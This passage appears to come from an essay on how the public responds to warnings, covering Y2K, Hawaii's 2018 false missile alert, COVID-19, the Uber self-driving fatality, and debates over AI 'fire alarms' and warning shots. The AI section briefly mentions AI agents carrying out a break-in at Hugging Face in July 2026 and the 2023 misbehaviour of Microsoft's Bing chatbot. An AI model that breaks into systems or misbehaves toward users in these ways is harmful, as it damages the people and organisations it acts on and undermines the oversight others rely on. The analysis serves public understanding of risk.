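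Quiggin answers that if late starters could rely on other people's work, Australia should have started late too. The argument is fair for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to write the tools and test the chips.

Both sides also cited small firms as evidence. In surveys before the New Year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, almost all of them invisible to the public. The engineers took this as evidence that the fault was real and widespread, while Quiggin took it as evidence that companies could wait to fix programs until they failed. They can both be right, because they disagreed about how much harm the fault would do before someone corrected it, not about whether programs contained it.

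Italy's experience is strong evidence against the predictions of failing power grids and empty shops. It is weaker evidence about banking and payroll systems, because Italy repaired some of its critical systems. Its experience therefore shows what happened under a small repair programme, which is roughly what Quiggin recommends, rather than under none. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, Frank Petersmark, who ran technology at an American insurer, says the code his company checked would certainly have failed. The same article gives an estimate by the research firm IDC that the world overspent by about $70 billion. IDC had put total spending at $320 billion, so its estimate implies that more than three quarters of the spending was justified.

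In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) compared the spending to fire insurance and said that companies which had done nothing were lucky. The comparison explains why the lack of a disaster doesn't mean the money was wasted. But it doesn't show that the amount spent was reasonable, which depends on how often unrepaired systems failed seriously, and very few did.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives rather than to fraud or panic. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would have gained little by being right, but would have been blamed, and in the United States probably sued, if anything broke. A manager who paid for full repairs could credit them for whatever went well. Sceptics also found it hard to get a hearing. Before the date change, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson wrote a paper, *The Millennium Bug*, which correctly predicted that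 the fears of chaos and famine were exaggerated. He offered it to prominent journalists, but they were not interested.

Afterwards, nobody had much reason to check whether the spending on Y2K had been worthwhile. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

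### What the public concluded

At first, most Americans thought the Y2K warnings were justified. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports a poll taken three days before New Year's Eve in which 59% called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% called them an unnecessary overreaction. When CBS asked after the date had passed why there had been so few problems, 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs, and 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. The absence of disaster therefore did not immediately make most people feel misled.

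That view did not last. Later in 2000, a survey of 1,750 technology professionals and consumers, cited by Quiggin, found that 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions in January 2024, 68% chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources" and 14% chose "a serious problem which was effectively managed". The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and some of YouGov's respondents were five years old in 1999. Still, opinion had moved from two to one in favor of the repairs to nearly five to one against them, although most people would have heard no new evidence about the danger. Even so, more people approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem.

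Memories of behaviour changed as well. Only 7% of YouGov's respondents recalled their family stockpiling supplies, whereas a quarter of adults had told CBS that they stocked up on food or water. About a third said they had been at least somewhat concerned at the time, but 72% remembered most other people being concerned. In Gallup's poll of mid-December 1999, only 29% were. Some people now cite Y2K as a reason to distrust experts, which the article in The Conversation criticises. These polls cannot show whether remembering one false alarm weakens the response to a later warning, which is a question for research on repeated alarms.

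## The Hawaii false missile alert of 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a message to phones, televisions and radios: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. North Korea had been testing missiles and threatening the United States, so the message was easy to believe. Gissing and Avci (2018) estimate in *The Hawaii nuclear alert* that people thought they had 12 to 15 minutes before the missile struck.

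### How the alert went out and why the correction was slow

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American alert systems. The night supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency planned a surprise missile drill for the incoming day shift. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, so was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretended to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included "this is not a drill".

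Three officers heard the recording. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". The officer chose the live alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages, then clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The same prompt appeared before tests, and the agency did not require a second person to approve the alert.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
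| 8:07 | The alert goes out |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and staff realise what has happened |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops further transmission, which neither recalls the alert nor sends an all-clear |
| 8:19 | Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress for Hawaii, has tweeted that the alert is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
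| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known his Twitter password, shares it |
| 8:30 | The agency phones federal officials about sending a correction to phones |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

The time of Gabbard's tweet comes from Government Technology's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust*, and the rest from Wiley. Gissing and Avci blame the delay on local officials' belief that they needed federal approval, but everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds of a federal official answering. The larger problem was that the agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready to send. According to the Commission's final report, summarised in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), calls from the public also swamped the agency's staff, and many 911 calls did not connect.

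### From receiving a warning to acting on it

Since at least the 1970s, researchers have studied what people do between hearing a warning and acting on it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reviews this research. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) sets out the usual account, in which people have to receive the warning, understand it, believe it, judge that it applies to them, and decide what to do. Along the way they look for confirmation from other people and sources, which researchers call milling.

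In Lindell and Perry's Protective Action Decision Model, people base these judgements on the warning, what they can see and hear for themselves, and what others around them are doing. From this they form views about the threat, the available ways of protecting themselves, and the people giving the advice. They then have to decide whether the threat is real, whether they need protection, what they could do, which option is best, and whether to do it now. When they can't answer one of these questions, they look for more information, so a warning that leaves questions open produces more milling.

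Gissing and Avci looked for these steps in 207 published news interviews with people who were in Hawaii that morning. Most of those who said how they heard had received the official message, but 17 had heard from a relative. The threat was easy to understand but the instruction was not, and 18 people said they did not know where to shelter. Tension with North Korea made the alert believable to 36 people, while four dismissed it because the outdoor sirens were silent. A missile aimed at Hawaii would have concerned almost everyone there, although two people expected it to miss or be shot down. People checked social media, websites and television, or contacted someone they knew. Sixteen took no action, and seven of them thought nothing could be done.

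Two studies seem to disagree about what most people did first. In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the study. Gissing and Avci counted 136 of their 207 interviewees, about two thirds, as having taken protective action, and estimated that 64 may not have checked the warning at all.

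Much of the difference comes from definitions. Gissing and Avci counted phoning relatives and packing a bag as protective action. The attempts to reach shelter they list total only 70 mentions, equivalent to about a third of the 207 interviewees. Their figure for people who did not check is also uncertain, because interviewees were not all asked the same questions, and someone who didn't mention checking may still have done it. The samples are also biased, because people recruited through social media were more likely to have consulted it, and reporters tend to choose people with dramatic stories. Taken together, the studies suggest that well under half went straight to shelter.

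Checking was reasonable, but it used up most of the time available. Gabbard's tweet, one of the first public corrections, came about 12 minutes after the alert. If the missile had been real, anyone who spent those 12 minutes looking for confirmation would have had at most three left.

### Fear during and after the alert

An official of the Federal Communications Commission told the Senate that the alert caused "widespread panic" (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). Many people were terrified. Gissing and Avci's interviewees described others crying and running, and 21 said they had felt panicked. But fear alone is not panic, and people who ran for shelter were doing what the alert told them to do. Jennifer Trivedi, who began interviewing people in Hawaii for the University of Delaware two days after the alert, was surprised at how calm they had been. Almost nobody used the word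 "panic", and they talked instead about their confusion over where to shelter and whether to fetch their children. Field research contradicts the common belief that disasters cause mass panic, which officials in Pennsylvania had also held in 1979.

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found similar confusion in 14,530 original tweets. Before the correction, people passed on the alert, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. In the 38 minutes afterwards, they also blamed the agency that sent the alert, complained that they had not known how to take shelter, and asked how they could trust the next alert. The study does not report how common each theme was. It also selected tweets by keyword, so some may have come from people far from Hawaii.

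Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver measured how long the fear lasted by analysing 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people who were probably Hawaii residents, covering six weeks before the alert and 18 days after it. *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* (Warren, 2019) reports that the share of tweets containing words such as "afraid" or "worried" rose from its usual 3% or so to about 8% on the day of the alert. The share kept rising until the correction at 8:45 and took about two days to settle. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* quotes Silver as surprised that anxiety persisted after 35,000 users had shared the early corrections. Some people did not know whether to believe the corrections either.

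The after-effects lasted longest in people whose earlier tweets had contained no anxious words. They took 41 hours to settle, and even then used more such words than before the alert. People who had used some anxious words took 23 hours. A small group that had used many used fewer after the alert, which Jones and Silver suggest may be because the threat put their other worries in perspective.

Chance variation in how often people use anxious words could explain much of the lasting difference between the groups. People who used none for six weeks can only increase their use, and people who used unusually many will probably use fewer later, with or without a missile alert. Chance does not explain the jump on the day of the alert. Word counts are also an uncertain measure of what people feel.

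*Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 209 residents of Oahu, the most populous island, in the weeks after the alert. Those who reported more anxiety during the alert were more likely to have made and practised an emergency plan since. The sample was not random, and anxious people may be more likely to plan anyway. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all people learn from a false alarm is to ignore the next one.

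### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

DeYoung and her colleagues found signs of a false-alarm effect in Hawaii, where respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. But nobody had asked them before the alert, and they may already have trusted tsunami warnings more because tsunamis, unlike missiles, have killed people in Hawaii.

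Tornado warnings are a better test, because American forecasters issue them often and most turn out to be false. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. If forecasters in a county issue 20 warnings and tornadoes follow five, the ratio is 75%, about the national average. Researchers also ask residents what they think the ratio is. The actual and perceived ratios can differ widely, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

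In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used the actual false alarm ratio to compare American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Death counts have an advantage over surveys because they don't rely on people remembering what they did. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that their model missed.

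In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed people directly and found that residents of counties with higher actual false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action after a warning, which supports Simmons and Sutter. However, residents' beliefs about the ratio were not clearly related to the actual figure. People might lose confidence after several false alarms without being able to estimate a percentage. Or something else about those counties may have made people less responsive.

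*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim et al., 2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that the actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. One possible reason is that people who follow warnings closely both notice more false alarms and take real warnings more seriously.

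The deaths are the strongest evidence for a false-alarm effect, but the surveys disagree, so the effect may not be large everywhere. The studies that found an effect examined repeated warnings about a familiar danger. They provide little evidence about the effect of a single false missile alert, or of a warning about a catastrophe decades away, which nobody can call false until then.

### The smoke-filled room

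Milling can calm people as well as alarm them, depending on what they see others doing. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Of those who sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did. When three ordinary students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even though it became thick enough to make people cough.

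If each student in a group of three had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, all three would have stayed silent only 1.6% of the time (0.25 cubed). In fact, all three stayed silent in about 63% of the groups. There were only eight groups, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for so large a gap.

The students may have been afraid of looking foolish, or they may have wrongly taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. In Hawaii, taking cues from others probably had the opposite effect, because people who looked around for confirmation often saw others who were frightened.

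### The argument that AI will have no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, applied the experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) begins by noting that people who would hesitate over smoke coming from under a door leave when a fire alarm rings, even though the alarm is weaker evidence of fire. He thinks this is because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

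Yudkowsky argues that no development in AI will serve the same purpose, because people will always be able to dispute what it means. When IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. Sceptical researchers have said they will believe AGI is near once they can see how to build it, or once their own work stops feeling difficult, but both signs would come too late to be useful. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. Yudkowsky was writing mainly about researchers who put off work on AI safety, and he concluded that if they waited for a signal, they would wait until it was too late.

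His "fire alarm" differs from a warning shot. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* explains that a fire alarm in his sense shows how capable AI has become and need not involve any damage or misbehaviour.

Grace (2021), a researcher who studies forecasts about AI, agrees that people show less fear when others are watching, but she thinks this slows their response to a danger rather than preventing it. Even real fire alarms do not remove the hesitation. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put after an alarm rang. Grace suspects that alarms mostly work because they wake people up, because the noise is unbearable, or because a university or employer has ordered everyone out. An order lets people leave without admitting that they are afraid.

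Her other evidence is historical. A few scientists' work raised concern about the ozone layer, and national bans on the responsible chemicals followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Biologists' worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, led to a safety conference while some colleagues still objected. Worry about climate change spread without any event that convinced everyone. In each case, some people risked embarrassment by speaking up early, which made it easier for others to follow.

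Grace admits that she knows some of these cases only slightly. They are also all dangers that people eventually took seriously, and dangers that everyone ignored until too late are less likely to come to mind. Her point that fire alarms are rare does not refute Yudkowsky, who also thought that AI would not have one. They disagree about whether people can respond well without one.

The Hawaii alert was about as close to Yudkowsky's fire alarm as a real warning can be. It was official, reached most people at the same moment, and included instructions, yet many of them still checked it before acting. This favours Grace's view that a public signal does not remove hesitation, although people there seem to have hesitated more from confusion than from embarrassment.

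The earlier cases also support her view. Opposition to nuclear power grew before Three Mile Island, and organisations paid for Y2K repairs before any serious failure. Managers could cite a deadline and the risk of lawsuits, so they could act without seeming frightened, as people can when they are ordered to leave a building.

Events since 2021 support Grace's view of belief about AI. By September 2026, most Americans were willing to tell Quinnipiac's interviewers that they had fears about human survival. No single event had settled the question for everyone. But Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain open to dispute. People disputed them even after AI researchers' public warnings that autumn.

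Polls are a weak test of his claim about embarrassment because interviewers question people one at a time, which is more like being the student alone with the smoke than being in the group. For the same reason, embarrassment is a poor explanation for why so few people named technology when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. Embarrassment could still keep worried people from raising the subject at work or joining a protest. To test that, researchers would have to compare what people say about AI in private with what they say and do in front of others.

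## COVID-19 before, during and after the crisis

People had weeks to act on the warnings about COVID-19, which were true, compared with minutes for the false alert in Hawaii. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when almost all known cases were in China, and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. Pollsters began asking about the virus early, and mobile phones recorded where people went, so researchers can compare what people believed with what they did almost week by week.

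### From February to mid-March 2020

In the first half of February, 36% of Americans told Gallup they were worried about being exposed to the virus. A month later, 60% were. One of the 15 people interviewed for *Exploring perceived risk for COVID-19 and its role in protective behavior*, a store worker, recalled that early on "everyone just thought that pandemic was a joke". Such memories can be unreliable, as the later polls on Y2K show, but this one is consistent with Gallup's finding that most Americans were not worried in early February.

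For *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,591 Americans between 11 and 16 March, and questioned 375 of them twice, about five days apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants put their own chance of infection at 43 on average. Those who answered twice gave higher figures the second time. They also said they were washing their hands and staying at home more, and were much less willing to go to events. The federal health agency advised against gatherings of 50 or more only on 15 March, when most of the second interviews took place, so that advice can explain little of the shift. Travel bans and other news that week may explain more.

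Participants thought they were less likely to catch the virus than the average person in their neighbourhood, their state or the country, which psychologists call optimism bias. The sample was young, with a median age of 30, so some participants may really have been at lower risk, but age explained only 0.5% of the variation in the bias. How likely people thought they were to catch the virus predicted what they did, but how ill they expected to become did not.

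About one participant in twelve had changed very little. These people tended to feel that the pandemic had not affected them, and they seldom searched for information about it, so a campaign that relies on people searching will miss them. By contrast, the people slowed down by milling in Hawaii were at least looking for answers.

Five days is very fast for a change in public opinion, but the virus was spreading faster. New infections in the United States were more than doubling every three days that week, according to *Know your epidemic, know your response* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2020). At that rate, they would have more than tripled between the two interviews.

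### How much of the fall in movement was voluntary

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone locations rather than surveys to measure behaviour, counting visits to 2.25 million American shops, restaurants and other businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the week of 12 April. States and counties were issuing stay-at-home orders in the same weeks. A simple comparison of places and weeks with and without an order suggests that the orders cut visits roughly in half, but it may overstate their effect, because a growing outbreak could have both frightened customers and prompted the orders.

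To separate the two causes, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) but on opposite sides of a legal boundary. For example, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under an order, while neighboring Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, never were. In zones like this one, visits collapsed on both sides, and the order made a difference of only about 7%. By this estimate, legal restrictions account for about 7 points of the 60-percentage-point fall in visits, or a little over a tenth.

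Several checks support the small estimate of the orders' effect. Visits started to drop before most orders took effect. When places lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5%, roughly the reverse of the 8% fall when the orders began. Customers didn't seem to rush out before the orders or drive to places without them to shop. They moved from busy stores to quieter ones in the same line of business and stayed away more where more people nearby had died, so their behavior doesn't look like panic.

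Because the method removes anything that affected both sides of a boundary equally, the "voluntary" share includes any effects of federal advice, employers sending staff home, and alarm that the Illinois order caused in Iowa. The 7 points measure only what a local order added, and government as a whole may have had a much larger effect. Goolsbee and Syverson cite an employment study that attributed 60% of job losses to state policies, although it could not rule out that the losses had begun earlier. They also cite a study of South Korea, where employment collapsed in regions with large outbreaks even though the government imposed no large lockdown.

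Even if these effects were large, millions of people changed their daily lives before anyone required them to. Unlike most people who hear a warning about AI, they could do something useful on their own.

### Party differences in the United States

Between March and July 2020, concern about COVID-19 in the United States rose more among Democrats than among Republicans. In mid-March, Pew Research Center found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans, counting independents who leaned towards each party, called the outbreak a major threat to the health of the population. In July the figures were 85% and 46%, so the gap had grown from 26 points to 39.

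Geography probably explains some of the early gap, because the first big outbreaks hit Democratic cities such as New York, and Goolsbee and Syverson found that people reacted to deaths nearby. It does not explain why the gap was wider in July, when the virus was spreading quickly through Republican states in the South. By then people were also hearing very different accounts of the danger from politicians they trusted. Concern about nuclear accidents and Y2K never divided Americans by party nearly this much.

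### The dispute over behavioural fatigue

British officials worried that the public would comply eagerly and then tire. At a press conference on 9 March 2020, Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, said that "if we go too early, people will understandably get fatigued". Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, made the same argument three days later. Britain locked down on 23 March, two weeks after Italy.

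Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, could not trace the idea's origin because every adviser and committee denied being its source. In its minutes for 13 March, the government's scientific advisory group conceded that the evidence on quarantine was "not strong" but called the effect "intuitive". By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists, including Harvey, had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence, but it produced none. Wood (2020) reported in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* that Robert West, who sat on the official panel of behavioural advisers, said the concept did not exist in behavioural science.

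Harvey looked for evidence of fatigue in earlier epidemics. During the 2009 flu pandemic, people in Hong Kong gradually stopped keeping their distance, but they were also becoming less worried, which could explain the change without fatigue. In Canada, some people quarantined during the 2003 SARS outbreak stayed in quarantine longer than they had to. Harvey also rejected the comparison with residents who stop evacuating after several false alarms. Staying at home reduces infections, whereas evacuating does not make a hurricane less likely, so people who understand this have a reason to keep staying at home.

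Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "fatigue". Harvey counted only something like muscle fatigue, which builds up with effort and goes away with rest. A person who breaks the rules because she misses her friends is not fatigued in this sense. But a minister deciding when to act needs to know whether people will break the rules, whatever their reason. Oliver (2020) addressed that question more directly in *Separating behavioural science from the herd*, arguing that people would reasonably find a strict lockdown hard to keep up.

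The best evidence on how adherence changed comes from Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*. They analysed 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries between April and November 2020, and adjusted for how strict each government's rules were at the time. The table shows the change in adherence on a five-point scale, compared with the first 30 days after a country's first restrictions.

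| Behaviour | After 150–180 days | After 210–240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Phone data from 124 countries showed the same dip and partial recovery in the time people spent at home. This evidence partly supports both sides. People did relax the more demanding precautions, as the officials had feared, but simple fatigue should have produced a steady decline, and mask-wearing should have fallen too. The recovery came in about October and November, and Petherick and colleagues do not claim to know its cause. They found smaller declines in countries where people trust one another more.

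Later research is also mixed. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* draws on 34,582 responses from Denmark and Germany. It defines fatigue more broadly than Harvey did, as weariness and a loss of motivation. People who scored higher on the scale said they followed the advice less, and an experiment that lowered people's motivation reduced their intention to comply. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 adults in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022 and found that adherence was mostly stable, even as support for the rules rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic.

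So there was probably some fatigue, but it was a poor reason to wait. The largest decline in the table, spread evenly over the five months, is about 0.03 points a week. Waiting a week would have preserved roughly that much compliance, while infections growing at the American rate would have multiplied at least fivefold in the same week.

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and cited modelling that estimated this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. A critic in UnHerd (2025) accused the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths. Goolsbee and Syverson's results are another reason for caution about that estimate. If many British people were already staying at home before 23 March, an earlier order would have changed less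 than modellers might assume.

It is also unclear how many of those deaths to blame on the idea of fatigue. Pagel points out in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that the government's scientific advisers recommended a lockdown no more than a week before it began. She thinks the idea of fatigue mainly delayed serious discussion of a lockdown. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the psychologist Stephen Reicher connected the idea with a view, influential in the British government, that ordinary people reason badly and become part of the problem in a crisis.

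### Concern and policy after the emergency

In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem. By the summer of 2022, the share had fallen to the low single digits. No other recent warning has drawn so much attention to a danger so quickly, yet that attention faded within about two years, while people were still dying of the disease.

Funding to prepare for the next pandemic also declined. President Biden's main spending plan originally included $30 billion for preparedness, but the smaller version Congress passed in 2022 left it out. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth about $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States did not join it and left the organisation in January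 2026.

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study them. The United States stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and lifted the moratorium in December 2017, according to Econlib. A 2021 Senate bill to bring back a stricter version stalled. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it at home until officials had written tougher rules.

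### Soares's argument that AI warning shots would change little

While that bill was stalled, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on extinction risk from AI, concluded from the pandemic that there was little reason to expect governments to handle AI well after a warning shot. In 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022), which he wrote as So8res, treats a ban on gain-of-function research as an easy test that governments failed. The public often paid for the research, few people had a stake in it, and a pandemic had just killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. AI would be much harder, because companies stand to make enormous profits and the argument for catastrophe is more abstract.

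Replying to Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objected that the pandemic is a single example, and that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Governments did take some large steps in response to COVID-19. They closed much of the world economy within weeks, and Britain approved a vaccine in December 2020. But these were responses to a disaster already under way, and Soares was asking whether a disaster makes governments prevent a worse one. The record after 2022 mostly supports him on that question.

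Other commenters pointed out that nobody had established where the virus came from. A government that believes the virus spread naturally from animals has no reason to treat the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments were also neglecting vaccines, which help whatever the virus's origin. He added that the difference between a possible laboratory leak and a confirmed one is much smaller than the difference between a misbehaving chatbot and a superintelligence.

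The 2025 order makes the objection about origins look stronger than it did in 2022. The administration that issued it says the virus came from a laboratory, and acted on that view. But the order came five years after the outbreak, and a delay that long may be far too long in the case of AI. The order also covers only federal money, and resulted more from a change of government than from decisive new evidence.

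Disputes over the cause should be less of a problem for AI, because companies often have records of what their systems did. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, investigators could establish whose agents had done it. But people can still dismiss an incident as a minor bug. The writer Gwern Branwen expected this in a remark about the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, quoted beneath *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. His reason was that a warning shot by definition does no serious harm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an event is more likely to make people take a risk seriously if it is early, vivid, sudden and surprising. COVID-19 was a vivid and sudden warning about pandemics, but not about laboratories, since nobody saw a leak happen.

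Other disasters have led to new laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and regulators tightened reactor safety rules after Three Mile Island. Soares's commenters also listed the bans on chemical weapons and on the gases that damage the ozone layer. One of them, Kaj Sotala, recalled that a researcher who had studied such cases concluded that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had turned out to have limited military use, and manufacturers could replace the gases. Many people want advanced AI, so by this reasoning it would be harder to ban.

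Shocks and warnings can also lead governments to pursue a technology. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the United States tried to catch up, and by 1959 it had tripled the budget of its main science agency, according to the essay *Warning shots*. Another commenter gave the example of the atomic bomb, which Western governments built in response to scientists' warnings that it was possible. An AI incident that frightens a government by showing how powerful AI systems are could therefore lead it to spend more on them.

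The pandemic is a reasonable guide to how quickly attention fades and how hard it is to get money for prevention afterward. It is a weaker guide to whether a government would restrict AI, because the outcome depended heavily on an unresolved question about one virus. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, replied to Soares that they had never mainly hoped for new laws. They expected a warning shot to change what AI developers do by convincing them that the risk is real and that they should put more work into safety. The success or failure of a ban on publicly funded virus research also doesn't show whether AI companies would respond that way.

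## Self-driving car crashes and trust in other AI systems

Self-driving cars provide one of the longest records of how people react when an AI system physically harms someone. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a drivers' club, has surveyed Americans about these cars since before one killed a pedestrian in 2018. Psychologists have also run experiments on spillover, in which people who learn that one AI system has failed lose trust in others.

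### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 300 feet away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

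The agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, Arizona's oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. These findings might have led readers to conclude more about Uber than about artificial intelligence. But the agency did not finish its investigation until late 2019, and AAA ran its next survey within weeks of the crash.

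### Fear before and after the crash

In December 2017, 63% of American drivers told AAA that they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Korosec (2018) reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* that the share had reached 73% by April 2018. If both polls were about as precise as AAA's 2025 survey, which had a margin of error of 4.4 points, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. It was steepest among millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to MIT Technology Review. More than 30,000 Americans die in traffic accidents every year, and few of those deaths affect national opinion. People presumably saw a death involving a self-driving car, like a small reactor accident, as a sign of what was to come.

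The longer series makes the crash look less important.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% |
| December 2017 | 63% | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% |
| 2019 | 71% | – |
| 2021 | 54% | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

Fear of self-driving cars had fallen by 15 points during 2017, and even after Herzberg's death it was lower than at the start of that year. It rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than it had after her death, although no single accident stands out as the reason. AAA had not expected that rise, according to Teslarati (2024).

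The survey figures don't show whether Herzberg's death had a lasting effect on public attitudes to self-driving cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reports that fear was almost as high in 2019 as in April 2018. The effect seemed to have disappeared by 2021, but the fall in fear after 2019 is hard to interpret because many more people said they were unsure. Their share rose from 4% in early 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Self-driving cars still seem scary to most Americans*, to 26% in 2025, according to KQAK. AAA interviewed people by telephone in 2019, whereas Kelley Blue Book describes the 2025 sample as a panel, whose members usually answer online. People choose "unsure" more readily when they can see it on a screen, so some of those who stopped saying "afraid" may have been no happier about the cars. Trust also fell, from 20% just after the crash to 13% in 2025.

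Some respondents may also have been thinking of cars with driver-support systems. In the 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Those systems require an attentive driver, but their crashes could have raised fear of self-driving cars.

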